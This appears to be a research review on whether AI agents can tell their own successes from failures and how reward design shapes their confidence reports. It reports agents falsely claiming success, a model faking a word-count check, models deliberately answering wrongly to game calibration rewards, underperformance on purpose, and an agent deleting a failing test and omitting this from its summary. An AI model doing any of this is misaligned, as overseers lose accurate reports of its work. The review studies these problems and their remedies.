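Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, built probes for three small coding models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The agents worked on command-line, database and Python tasks, with at most ten turns each. One probe averaged the model's final-layer activity at the end of each action over the run, leaving out the moment of submission. It then compressed the average to 64 numbers and used those to predict success. A second probe measured how far the model's internal activity moved from one stage of the run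 to the next.

Across the nine combinations of model and task type, the first probe scored AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84. The probabilities the models gave their own words did much worse, between 0.45 and 0.70. The fairest comparison is with a method that tracks how those probabilities change during a run, and the better of the two probes beat it every time, by 0.03 to 0.14. So a model's internal activity seems to carry some information about success that its word probabilities don't.

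The gap between the probes' 0.84 and the 0.55 that Claude's stated estimates achieved isn't good evidence that agents know far more than they report. The two figures come from different models doing different tasks, and Mammen and colleagues didn't compare their probes with stated confidence. The probes also learned from labelled examples of success and failure, while the agents in the other studies had to answer without that training.

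A deeper problem with most results of this kind is that the probe may only be detecting which tasks are hard. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give an example in which an agent attempts two tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores each attempt only by how often the agent fails that task has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts, even though it can't distinguish successes from failures within either task.

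The effect is even stronger on real benchmarks. More than 99.9% of the success–failure pairs behind a typical AUROC come from different tasks or different models. In one dataset, a predictor that used only difficulty reached an AUROC of 0.945 without looking at any runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared successes and failures by the same model at the same task. Early in a run, monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55, and probes of internal activity were also weak. The signal grew stronger later in the run and was clearer for weaker agents.

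Mammen and colleagues had their models always choose the most likely next word, so repeated attempts at a task would have turned out much the same. Their results therefore can't distinguish a model's sense that an attempt is going badly from its sense that the task is hard. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) trains a separate probe at each step of an agent's run, which could show when information about success appears, but such probes also need to be checked to see whether they detect success or only task difficulty.

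The problem with difficulty makes the results for stated confidence look worse. Kaddour and colleagues also compared estimates across different tasks, so their estimators could have scored well just by spotting the hard ones, yet they barely beat guessing. Task difficulty may also explain why the estimates made before the work held up so well. If an estimator can judge only how hard a task is, it can do that from the task description.

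In Kumaran's work on Gemma 4 31B, probes of the model's activity predicted whether it would stand by an answer much better than they predicted whether the answer was right. A probe trained on an agent's claims of success could likewise detect how committed the agent is to its work, and that commitment may be strong even when the patch is broken.

### What would settle it

A decisive experiment would need the same agent to attempt each task many times, so that researchers could compare successes and failures of equal difficulty. Only tasks with mixed results allow this comparison. In one dataset that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used, an agent attempted 500 tasks ten times each and had mixed results on 203, which leaves about 2,000 useful runs. For each run, the researchers would record the agent's final message, the probability of success it states when asked neutrally, and its internal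 activity just before it writes the message. They could then measure how well each separates successes from failures.

| Final message | Stated probability | Probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | Poor | The agent doesn't have the information |
| Poor | Poor | Good | The information exists but doesn't reach its words |
| Poor | Good | Good | The agent can state it, but its report leaves it out |

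The middle row would need further checks. An accurate probe may only be detecting evidence in the transcript, such as an error message that the agent never took into account. To test this, the researchers could have an unrelated model read the same transcript and train a probe on that model's activity. If the second probe were equally accurate, the first would show what the transcript contains, not what the agent had worked out. The researchers could also push the agent's activity in the direction that the probe associates with failure. If the agent then reran its tests or lowered its estimate, it would be using the information. If nothing changed, it would be hard to justify saying that the agent knew it had failed.

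A simpler test needs no access to the model's internals. An agent finishes ten tasks, reports on each, and can then recheck any two before handing over the work. If four of the ten have failed, choosing two at random would catch 0.8 failures on average. An agent that reported success on all ten but regularly chose two of the failures to recheck would have had information about its failures that it left out of its reports.

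## How does reinforcement learning change what agents report?

If an agent's reports leave out information it has about its failures, its training may be the reason. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that look good to raters, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that an automatic check finds correct.

The first kind could teach a model to sound too sure of itself. The second doesn't reward a confident tone, because tone doesn't affect the result of a test suite. But a reward for being right usually ignores how sure the model said it was, so the model has no reason to report its confidence accurately.

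### What raters reward

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Tulu 2 7B, before and after RLHF. (Tulu was trained with direct preference optimisation, the method that later calmed Gemma.) The models answered common-sense questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Their ratings covered much of the scale before RLHF, but most were near the top afterwards.

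The researchers suspected the reward models, which stand in for human raters during training. They took answers from a standard test of reward models, added a line giving a random confidence score, and compared high-confidence (7 to 10) and low-confidence (0 to 3) versions of each answer. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence version higher, even for answers that people had rejected. A model trained with such a reward model can get a higher reward on every answer, right or wrong, by claiming to be sure. Preference data rarely contains explicit confidence scores, so the reward models had probably learned to favor assured answers more generally.

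Leng and colleagues tried two corrections, both named after PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO-M retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers that people chose and low confidence on answers they rejected. PPO-C keeps the old reward model and adjusts its score:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer with the confidence line removed, the average is a running mean of past rewards, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point above average, stating 100% confidence adds a point and stating 0% subtracts one. If it scores one point below average, these effects reverse.

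The table shows how Llama 3 8B did on the common-sense questions when it answered without written reasoning.

| Training | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 71.8% | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 76.4% | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| RLHF with some prompts asking for confidence | 77.5% | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.05 | 0.58 |

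The third row is the clearest sign of the reward model's bias. Its accuracy and calibration error fit a model that claims almost 100% confidence every time, and its AUROC is close to chance. Both corrections brought confidence closer to accuracy, but neither made the model better than it was before RLHF at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. PPO-C could hardly have taught the model to state good probabilities, because its adjustment is linear in s. However good the model expects its answer to be, the confidence that maximizes expected reward is always either 0% or 100%.

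In the table, ordinary RLHF also reduced calibration error, because accuracy rose more than confidence. With direct answers, the error fell on four of the six question sets for Llama 3 but rose on five of the six for another model, Mistral 7B. Leng and colleagues' general statement that ordinary RLHF worsens calibration therefore fits Mistral better than Llama. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues later found worse calibration in a larger Llama model after post-training, but their comparison covered all post-training, not only RLHF.

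### Do wrong answers become more convincing?

RLHF might also teach models to hide their mistakes from the people who check them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF, the share of programs that people approved rose by 14 percentage points, but the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. Among problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of programs that people accepted rose from 30% to 48%. For wrong answers about texts, it rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another.

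These numbers are now weak evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They dispute whether the study showed ordinary RLHF misleading people, but not that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to do so.

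The programming reward shows how such an incentive can arise. Wen and colleagues noticed that their evaluators mostly tried a few simple tests, so in training they gave full reward to any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, even if it handled only easy inputs. Models they trained on correctness itself misled people far less. That result fits the explanation, though bugs in the code could also have affected it.

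### Why being right is not enough

Suppose that a model answers a question and states a confidence c, and that the answer has a probability p of being right. RLVR typically pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the expected reward is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

If a model's reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its stated confidence doesn't affect the reward. A model with a 30% chance of being right receives 0.3 on average whether it says it is 30% confident, says it is 90% confident or gives no confidence level. Similarly, an agent whose reward comes only from hidden tests receives the same reward for reporting "Everything works" as for "I couldn't fix this" if the code is the same.

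A reward for correctness alone doesn't correct overconfidence, but that doesn't explain why models become overconfident. In practice, stated confidence tends to start high and stay there. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. With a reward for correctness only, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. The trained model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50). Its calibration error was 0.37, which is what a model with that accuracy would get by always claiming 100% confidence.

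Its calibration had still improved on these questions, because the untrained model was nearly as confident but much less accurate, with a calibration error of 0.53. On six other question sets, where training barely changed accuracy, calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. This kind of training can therefore shrink the gap between confidence and accuracy by making answers more accurate, while leaving the confidence itself useless. It is too simple to say that the training makes models overconfident.

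### A reward for stating the true probability

Damani and colleagues added a second part to the reward, based on the Brier score. A right answer now earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². The expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p) × (−c²) = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

The last term is a penalty for any difference between the stated confidence and the true probability. It disappears only when c = p, so the honest number earns the most. For a model with a 30% chance of being right, the rewards are:

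| Stated confidence | If right | If wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |

An honest model's expected reward is p², so it also gains by getting more answers right. Raising its chance of a correct answer from 30% to 50% raises its expected reward from 0.09 to 0.25. The gain is much smaller on very hard questions, where going from 5% to 15% adds only 0.02, compared with 0.10 under the plain correctness reward.

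### Wrong on purpose

Used alone, the Brier score can reward a model for answering wrongly on purpose. Without the extra point for a right answer, a model that states confidence c receives −(1 − c)² if it is right and −c² if it is wrong. If it honestly states its chance of being right, p, its average reward is −p(1 − p), which is −0.21 for a 30% chance and −0.09 for a 90% chance. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and claims 0% confidence receives 0, the highest reward available. The equivalent for a coding agent would be to break the program and then truthfully report that it is broken.

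Models do learn this trick. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 3B on maths problems with the Brier score as its only reward for answers. Its accuracy fell to 0.01%, compared with 67% with a plain correctness reward. On reading questions, a larger model, Qwen 3 4B, declined to answer about 94% of the time.

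A milder version appears when the Brier part counts double. An honest model then earns p × (2p − 1) on average, which is negative when the model is more likely to be wrong than right, so it does better to give up on those questions. Tan and colleagues tested this on reading questions, removing two paragraphs from each. They removed both of the paragraphs needed for the answer from the hard questions, one from the medium questions, and neither from the easy questions.

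| Qwen 2.5 3B | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness plus double Brier score | 53% | 23% | 10% |

In eight attempts at one question, the model trained with the double Brier score gave non-answers such as "Unknown" six times, with 0% confidence. The other two times it answered "Hog", with 60% and 70% confidence.

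That model had learned to stop trying, yet an evaluator who measured only self-assessment and ignored accuracy would have picked it. Its AUROC over all the questions was 0.89, against 0.75 for the model with the normal weighting, because wrong answers that come with a confidence of zero are easy to sort.

The normal weighting gives no incentive to fail on purpose, but it seems to affect how readily a model declines. On the hard reading questions, Qwen 3 4B declined 6% of the time after training on correctness alone and 25% of the time after training with the combined reward. Its accuracy was 21% and 19%, respectively. The model may have declined more often with the combined reward because that reward increases little when a very low chance of success improves. Declining was also reasonable, since the paragraphs needed to answer these questions were missing. The model had declined 27% of the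 time before this training, so training on correctness alone had mostly taught it to guess.

### What the combined reward achieved

Damani and colleagues compared training with the combined reward to training with the usual one, and to using a second model trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right. The first three columns of numbers cover the kind of question used in training, and the last three are averages over six other datasets.

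| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

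The combined reward lowered accuracy by about one point and almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions. On unfamiliar questions, the error was less than half of what it was with the correctness reward, but still high at 0.21. The model could also give high confidence to several contradictory answers.

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than the instruction to think about uncertainty. When the researchers asked the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a confidence number, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The other model's error rose from 0.03 to 0.09 when they told it to skip that analysis.

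The results on maths were less one-sided, with an AUROC of 0.78 for the second model and 0.67 for the combined reward. Damani and colleagues closed the gap by first showing their model 500 examples with written analyses of uncertainty. But that version answered only 43.8% of questions in other subjects correctly, down from 47.8% before any training.

The rise in AUROC matters more than the fall in calibration error, because simple recalibration can't produce it. But some of the rise may come from an easy cue, because Damani and colleagues had also removed paragraphs from their reading questions, and a model could improve its score just by noticing when the necessary facts were missing. Tan and colleagues published separate figures for each level of difficulty, which allows a partial check. With the combined reward, Qwen 2.5 3B had an AUROC of 0.75 on all the reading questions, and 0.64, 0.67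 and 0.78 on the easy, medium and hard ones. With the correctness reward, no group was above 0.53. So the model learned something beyond spotting missing paragraphs, but on two of the three groups it learned less than the overall figure suggests.

### Penalties for guessing

Another approach sets rules like those of an exam. Adam Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that scoring only correct answers encourages models to guess. Under the rules that Tan and colleagues take from their work, the examiner chooses a threshold t. A right answer earns 1, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). Answering then pays only if

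p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0, which means p > t

A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75%, and 9 points at 90%. A model with a 30% chance of being right would lose 1.8 points on average by answering at the 75% threshold, so it should decline. This scoring is the earlier grader model with perfect checking and no points for admitting failure.

Stating a confidence is like taking many of these exams at once. A model that says 60% answers in every exam with a threshold below 60% and declines in the rest. Tan and colleagues prove that any reward that encourages both honest confidence and best effort is a weighted sum of the scores on such exams, apart from fixed amounts. The combined reward gives an exam with threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t), so the lenient exams, where mistakes lose few points, count the most. Giving every exam the same weight produces a stricter reward,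 which Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid. For a stated confidence c, it gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one.

### From overconfident to underconfident

Tan and colleagues used this freedom to arrange eight rewards from most to least tolerant of overconfidence. All except plain correctness, which doesn't depend on the stated confidence, give the highest expected reward when a model states its true chance of being right. They differ in how heavily they penalize mistakes. The table shows the expected loss for a model with a true 50% chance of being right.

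| Reward | Loss from saying 70% | Loss from saying 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| Combined reward | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.055 | 0.032 |

A model that could find the best answer every time would end up calibrated under any of the last three. A model that is unsure of its chances should lean towards the mistake with the smaller penalty.

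The researchers trained three small models, Qwen 2.5 3B, Qwen 3 4B and Google's Gemma 4 E2B. BigMath and DeepMath are collections of maths problems, HotpotQA contains reading questions, and the modified version of HotpotQA has paragraphs missing. The next table shows average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, so positive numbers mean overconfidence. The rewards are listed from most to least tolerant of overconfidence. A higher number after "Overconfidence" means more tolerance, and a higher number after "Underconfidence" means less.

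| Model and questions | Correctness only | Overconfidence-1000 | Combined reward | Underconfidence-4 | Brier-log hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, BigMath | +32 | +18 | +2 | −4 | +1 |
| Qwen 2.5, DeepMath | +57 | +8 | −1 | −4 | −3 |
| Qwen 2.5, HotpotQA | +33 | +33 | +12 | +11 | +11 |
| Qwen 2.5, modified HotpotQA | +55 | +23 | +6 | +6 | +5 |
| Qwen 3, modified HotpotQA | +38 | +33 | +15 | +16 | +18 |
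| Qwen 3, DeepMath | +45 | +10 | +6 | +7 | +6 |
| Gemma 4, modified HotpotQA | +59 | +39 | −6 | +2 | +2 |

Reward design can therefore push the same model towards overconfidence or underconfidence, though very unequally. On BigMath, Qwen 2.5 ended up anywhere from 32 points overconfident to 4 points underconfident, depending only on the reward. Most of the change comes from rewarding stated confidence at all, and the results in the columns to the right of the combined reward hardly differ from its results. Tan and colleagues tested three rewards that lean towards underconfidence. Models trained on them were less overconfident than models trained on the tolerant rewards, but were still overconfident in 18 of 21 runs.

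Tan and colleagues note one exception to the overall trend, Qwen 3 on DeepMath. With three of the eight rewards, more than half of that model's responses had an invalid format, possibly because they were cut off for length. One of those rewards was Underconfidence-1, which left the model 35 points overconfident. The invalid responses probably explain that result more than the reward does.

The averages also hide errors in opposite directions. The table below gives Qwen 2.5's average confidence on BigMath by difficulty. Accuracy was nearly the same under all three rewards.

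| BigMath problems | Accuracy | Confidence, correctness only | Confidence, combined reward | Confidence, Underconfidence-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95–96% | 99% | 86% | 83% |
| Medium | 75–76% | 99% | 72% | 64% |
| Hard | 31–33% | 99% | 50% | 44% |

With the correctness reward, the model was equally confident on all problems. The combined reward taught it to lower its confidence on harder problems, but not far enough. It was about 9 points underconfident on easy problems and 19 points overconfident on hard ones, errors that nearly cancel in the average. Underconfidence-4 mostly lowered its confidence at every difficulty level. That reduced the error on hard problems to 11 points, but raised it to 12 on easy problems and 11 on medium ones.

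### From answers to finished tasks

These experiments trained small models on questions with one short answer, which is different from training an agent that reports on an hour of work. Agent training usually scores the whole run once, so the final message is a tiny part of what earned the reward. The report also usually consists of claims in prose rather than a confidence percentage. Rewarding accurate confidence about the outcome wouldn't stop an agent from claiming to have read files it never opened.

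The combined reward also gives agents a reason to test their work before reporting on it, an advantage that doesn't show up with single answers. Suppose an agent's fix has a 50% chance of being right. If the agent honestly reports 50%, its average reward is 0.25. If it first runs a test that shows for certain whether the fix works, it can report 100% after a pass and 0% after a failure. Its average reward is then 0.5, even if it never repairs a failed fix. A weaker test that moves its estimate to either 80% or 20% gives (0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 0.34. Under a plain correctness reward, running the test adds nothing to the agent's reward unless it goes on to repair the code. This might be one reason the agents Greenblatt describes were so reluctant to test their work from end to end.

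Some evidence on agents exists, but it doesn't directly address this question. Højmark and colleagues tested whether o3 broke promises, not how it reported finished work. Nobody ran the file reviews on an OpenAI model that hadn't received the company's training on impossible tasks.

A direct test would start with one agent and train three copies on the same coding tasks. The first copy would earn reward only for passing hidden tests. The second would also be rewarded according to a rater model's score for its final message, and the third would instead add the Brier-based reward for a stated probability of success. Researchers would compare all three with the original agent on new tasks, counting false claims of success and successes reported as failures. They would also send a mistaken complaint after some of the successful runs and count how often each agent wrongly agrees that its work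 failed.

Training changes both how well an agent works and how it reports on that work, so the effect on reporting is hard to isolate. A better agent fails on fewer tasks, but its remaining failures may be harder to notice, so its overclaim rate could rise even if it reported as honestly as before. To separate the two effects, the researchers could give every copy the same set of finished runs, placed in the conversation as if they were its own, and ask each for a final report. Any difference between the reports would then come from how the copies judge and describe work, not from how well they do it.

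If false claims increased only in the second copy, the rater's preferences would be the likely cause. If they also increased in the first copy, neglect of the report would be enough to explain the increase. Detecting a rise in the overclaim rate from 40% to 50% would take about 400 failed runs per copy, or fewer if every copy reports on the same runs.

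## Can both errors be reduced at once?

To reduce both overclaiming and underclaiming, a remedy has to make an agent better at telling success from failure, because moving the reporting threshold only reduces one error by increasing the other. Most remedies cut overclaiming, so it matters whether agents still recognize work that succeeded. The earlier results are mixed. Telling estimators to look for bugs mostly lowered their confidence, and nobody measured whether the fix that calmed Gemma changed its judgement.

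Changing an agent's instructions can greatly reduce false claims of success. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 tasks in which a tool had already failed, for example because an attachment was missing or a test run had crashed. With ordinary instructions, 22.8% of replies falsely reported success. An instruction not to claim anything unsupported lowered this to 9.3%, and requiring four fields in the reply (status, evidence, limitation and next action) lowered it to 0.8%. Useful replies rose from 75% to 99%, so the models weren't simply refusing to help.

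But the tool failed in every task, so this is another failure-only test. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they would need matching tasks with working tools to find out whether the format makes models report failure on work they finished. Those tasks would be easy to run, but until somebody runs them, the 0.8% covers only one of the two errors.

### Training agents to predict the outcome

Hathidara trained agents in three simulated environments: ALFWorld (household chores described in text), TextWorld (text adventure games) and WebShop (an online shop). At every step, the agent, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, wrote its next action and an estimate, from 0 to 100, of the chance that the whole attempt would succeed. The basic reward for this estimate used the Brier score, like the calibration rewards for single answers, but it depended on the outcome of the whole attempt, which could be dozens of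 steps away.

In the offline version, the model trained on recordings of earlier attempts. The table gives the AUROC for predicting success from a single step.

| | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| The same, with the effect of step number and output length removed | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
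| Untrained model's certainty about its own wording | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

The rise reflects a real improvement in telling success from failure, though the WebShop figures rest on only about 20 successful steps. The last row is more surprising because it shows that, before any training, the probabilities the model assigned to its own words already predicted success about as well as the numbers it stated after training. The training may therefore have mostly taught the model to state something it was already computing.

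In the online version, the agent trained on its own live attempts in ALFWorld, with six attempts at each task. Four variants of the reward lowered expected calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Hathidara attributes much of this improvement to the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only about 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts. (About 20% of attempts succeeded, but failed attempts ran longer and so contributed more steps.) An agent that reported 6% confidence at every step would have had almost no calibration error and about the same Brier score as the trained agents.

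The better evidence is the AUROC over the first three steps, which rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Suppose the confidence scores for successful and failed attempts follow bell curves of equal width, and the agent's owner accepts wrongly doubting 20% of the steps from successful attempts. The owner would then wrongly trust 56% of the steps from failed attempts at an AUROC of 0.69, and 38% at 0.79. The agents still solved about as many tasks as before.

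However, they had mainly learned which tasks they fail, not which attempts. Among attempts at the same task, AUROC over those early steps was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no significant change. The trained agents could also rank tasks at the first step, before seeing the result of any action. The training method helps explain this. When all six attempts at a task fail, the reward pushes confidence down at every step of all six, and the agent has no example of a good attempt in that group to learn from.

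The results on TextWorld were slightly more encouraging. Hathidara found a gain of 0.07 over the first three steps when comparing attempts at the same task before and after training. But the trained agent scored only 0.51 on this measure, about chance, and a control agent that had only learned to write its confidence in the right format scored 0.52.

An airline could use such an agent to decide which requests to give to a person from the start. Both error rates would fall across a mix of easy and hard requests. But the trained agent's confidence would be weak evidence of whether this particular refund went through.

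### Search results and error messages

An agent's tools also affect its confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B: one without tools, one told to use tools, and one trained to use them. The table gives each version's average confidence on questions that all three got wrong.

| Tool and questions | No tool | Told to use it | Trained to use it |
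|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| Search, HotpotQA | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| Running code, AIME 2024 | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| Running code, AIME 2025 | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| Running code, MATH-500 | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident, though still 87% sure of them. Xuan and colleagues suggest that a search almost always returns something, which the model treats as having found the answer, whereas faulty code produces an error message. This is plausible, but they tested search only on factual questions and code only on maths, so the subject could account for some of the difference. They also measured confidence only on wrong answers, so running code may have lowered confidence in right answers too.

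They then trained search agents with a reward for both accuracy and calibration. Under the combined reward described earlier, a right answer and a wrong answer both earn 0 if the model states 0% confidence. Xuan and colleagues designed a reward that always pays more for a right answer:

right answer: 1 + β₁ × [1 − (1 − c)²]

wrong answer: −β₂ × c²

Here c is the stated confidence. A right answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, so the model never gains by failing on purpose. If the weights β₁ and β₂ are equal, the model earns most by stating its true chance of being right. If β₂ is twice β₁, a model with a 50% chance of being right earns most by stating 33%. Changing the weights alone can therefore replace overclaiming with underclaiming.

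These are the results on HotpotQA, with accuracy first, then calibration error, then AUROC.

| Model | Reward for correctness | Combined reward | Separated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.4%, 0.70, 0.60 | 24.3%, 0.15, 0.90 | 29.2%, 0.29, 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.8%, 0.42, 0.55 | 48.7%, 0.33, 0.58 | 56.8%, 0.33, 0.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.6%, 0.41, 0.67 | 36.6%, 0.18, 0.86 | 45.9%, 0.27, 0.74 |

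The combined reward gave the smallest model an excellent AUROC but lowered its accuracy, from 43.1% to 22.3% on Natural Questions. The likely reason is the one Tan and colleagues found, that a model's right and wrong answers are very easy to tell apart when it gives up on questions and reports 0% confidence. The separated reward kept accuracy about level or raised it, and improved AUROC by 0.07 to 0.09, so it passes the discrimination test.

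This training did not lower both errors, though, at least for the smallest model. That model's calibration error and Brier score on HotpotQA were almost equal, at 0.286 and 0.289, as happens when a model's stated confidence is always near 0% or 100%. If this model's was, its accuracy and AUROC imply that it gave roughly 37% of its right answers a confidence near 0%, and roughly 25% of its wrong answers a confidence near 100%. Before the training it had been very confident almost every time, so overclaiming fell a long way, but underclaiming rose from very little to more than a third of right answers. Because the model used almost no intermediate confidence values, its owner couldn't recover those answers by lowering the confidence cut-off.

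### A second report that only has to be honest

Users can't learn what went wrong from a number. OpenAI has tried training models to write a second report, called a confession, after they answer. A system message asks the model to list the instructions its answer should have followed, say whether it followed each one, and note any doubts or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a tip line where wrongdoers can collect a reward for turning themselves in and still keep what they stole.

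They expect honesty to earn more reward because it is usually easier than a convincing lie. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution, so faking it earns more reward on average. But if the model is then asked to confess, it can point to the line that fakes the test, and a judge can easily confirm this. Even if a denial would fool the judge half the time, admitting the fake earns more reward as long as the judge accepts true admissions more than half the time.

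OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, which fooled the judge more and more often. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, but they still became more accurate during training, and by the end the model admitted nearly all its failures.

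Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after training, on tests that provoke particular kinds of bad behaviour. Another model sorted each confession into one of five groups.

| What the confession says about the bad behaviour | Correct if it occurred | Correct if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| It happened, and an objective failed because of it | Yes | No |
| It happened, but no objective failed because of it | No | No |
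| The model is unsure whether it happened | No | No |
| Nothing | No | Yes |
| It did not happen | No | Yes |

When the model had behaved badly, training produced more full admissions and fewer unsure confessions. When it hadn't, training changed little, because most confessions were already correct. A better ability to tell the two cases apart would produce this pattern. The main exception was a test of deliberate underperformance, where the trained model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to avoid scoring too well.

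The evidence on false admissions is weaker than that on missed ones. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) reports an average rate of 4.4% for missed confessions, in which the model broke its instructions and didn't admit it. That figure excludes cases in which the model followed its instructions and confessed anyway. In the word-counting test, confessions were also very accurate when the model had complied. But the five-way grading covers only one named behaviour in each test. If a model confessed to some other fault that never happened, the grader could classify the confession as "nothing" and count it as correct.

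The reward could even encourage false admissions, because the judge can't check them against what happened. A judge that accepts vague admissions too easily would teach a model to confess just in case, as would the graders described earlier that never check admissions of failure. A neutral request for a confession is also much gentler than the accusations in Mao and colleagues' tests.

Sincere mistakes are harder to detect through confessions. According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from real confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. A model that misread a file will probably misread it again when it writes the confession, whereas a model that faked a test can report doing so. A confession might well have exposed the agent in Transluce's study that deleted a failing test and left this out of its summary, but it would do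 much less for an agent that mistakes a broken patch for a working one.

Confessions therefore do more to fix reports that leave out what the model noticed than to fix poor evaluation. Barak and colleagues also propose testing whether a model confesses more accurately about its own work than about another model's. If it does, it has some information about its work that a reader of the transcript lacks.

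### Letting records decide

An agent that confesses is still judging its own work. The alternative is to use tests and records to determine whether a task is complete, and to use the agent's account only to show people where to look.

*Loop Engineering* (2026) sets out strict evidence rules for coding agents. Each piece of evidence records the claim it supports, the item and version checked, the checker, the result and the time. A task can close only if every required claim has a passing check on the current version. If an agent edits even one line after running the tests, it has to run them again. Each check supports only its own claim, so a successful build doesn't prove that the website loads.

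The airline could keep a refund request open until the payment record shows $686. This check would have shown that one refund never happened and that the other did. When the customer writes "I don't think that went through", the system would look up the payment rather than rely on the agent, which might back down too easily. External checks can therefore reduce both errors even if the agent's judgement doesn't improve.

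The check has to read the record that the action was supposed to change. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, some websites returned a forged success message without saving the change, and 70% of the runs with this kind of fault failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a request to return an item, got the forged message and stopped without checking the order's status. A system that accepted the message as evidence would have made the same mistake. *Loop Engineering* recommends taking evidence, where practical, from a different system than the one that performed the action.

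Checks that agents devise themselves are a weaker substitute. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the official tests on the first complete solution from each run by ten command-line agents, then compared the results with the agents' own checks. The agents almost always checked their work. They accepted 90% of the correct solutions but detected only 61% of the wrong ones.

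Those two figures give a d′ of about 1.6, compared with less than 0.6 for the invented Agent A. Even so, when an agent's checks found no error, the solution was correct only 52% of the time. The published rates imply that roughly 31% of all first solutions were correct. When the checks found an error, they were right 93% of the time.

Final reports show a similar imbalance. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, nine final reports contradicted the record, and in all nine the agent had claimed completion. None of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted failure or partial completion contradicted the record. An agent's voluntary admission therefore deserves more trust than a claim of success. But Mao and colleagues found that admissions made under pressure from a user are unreliable in many models.

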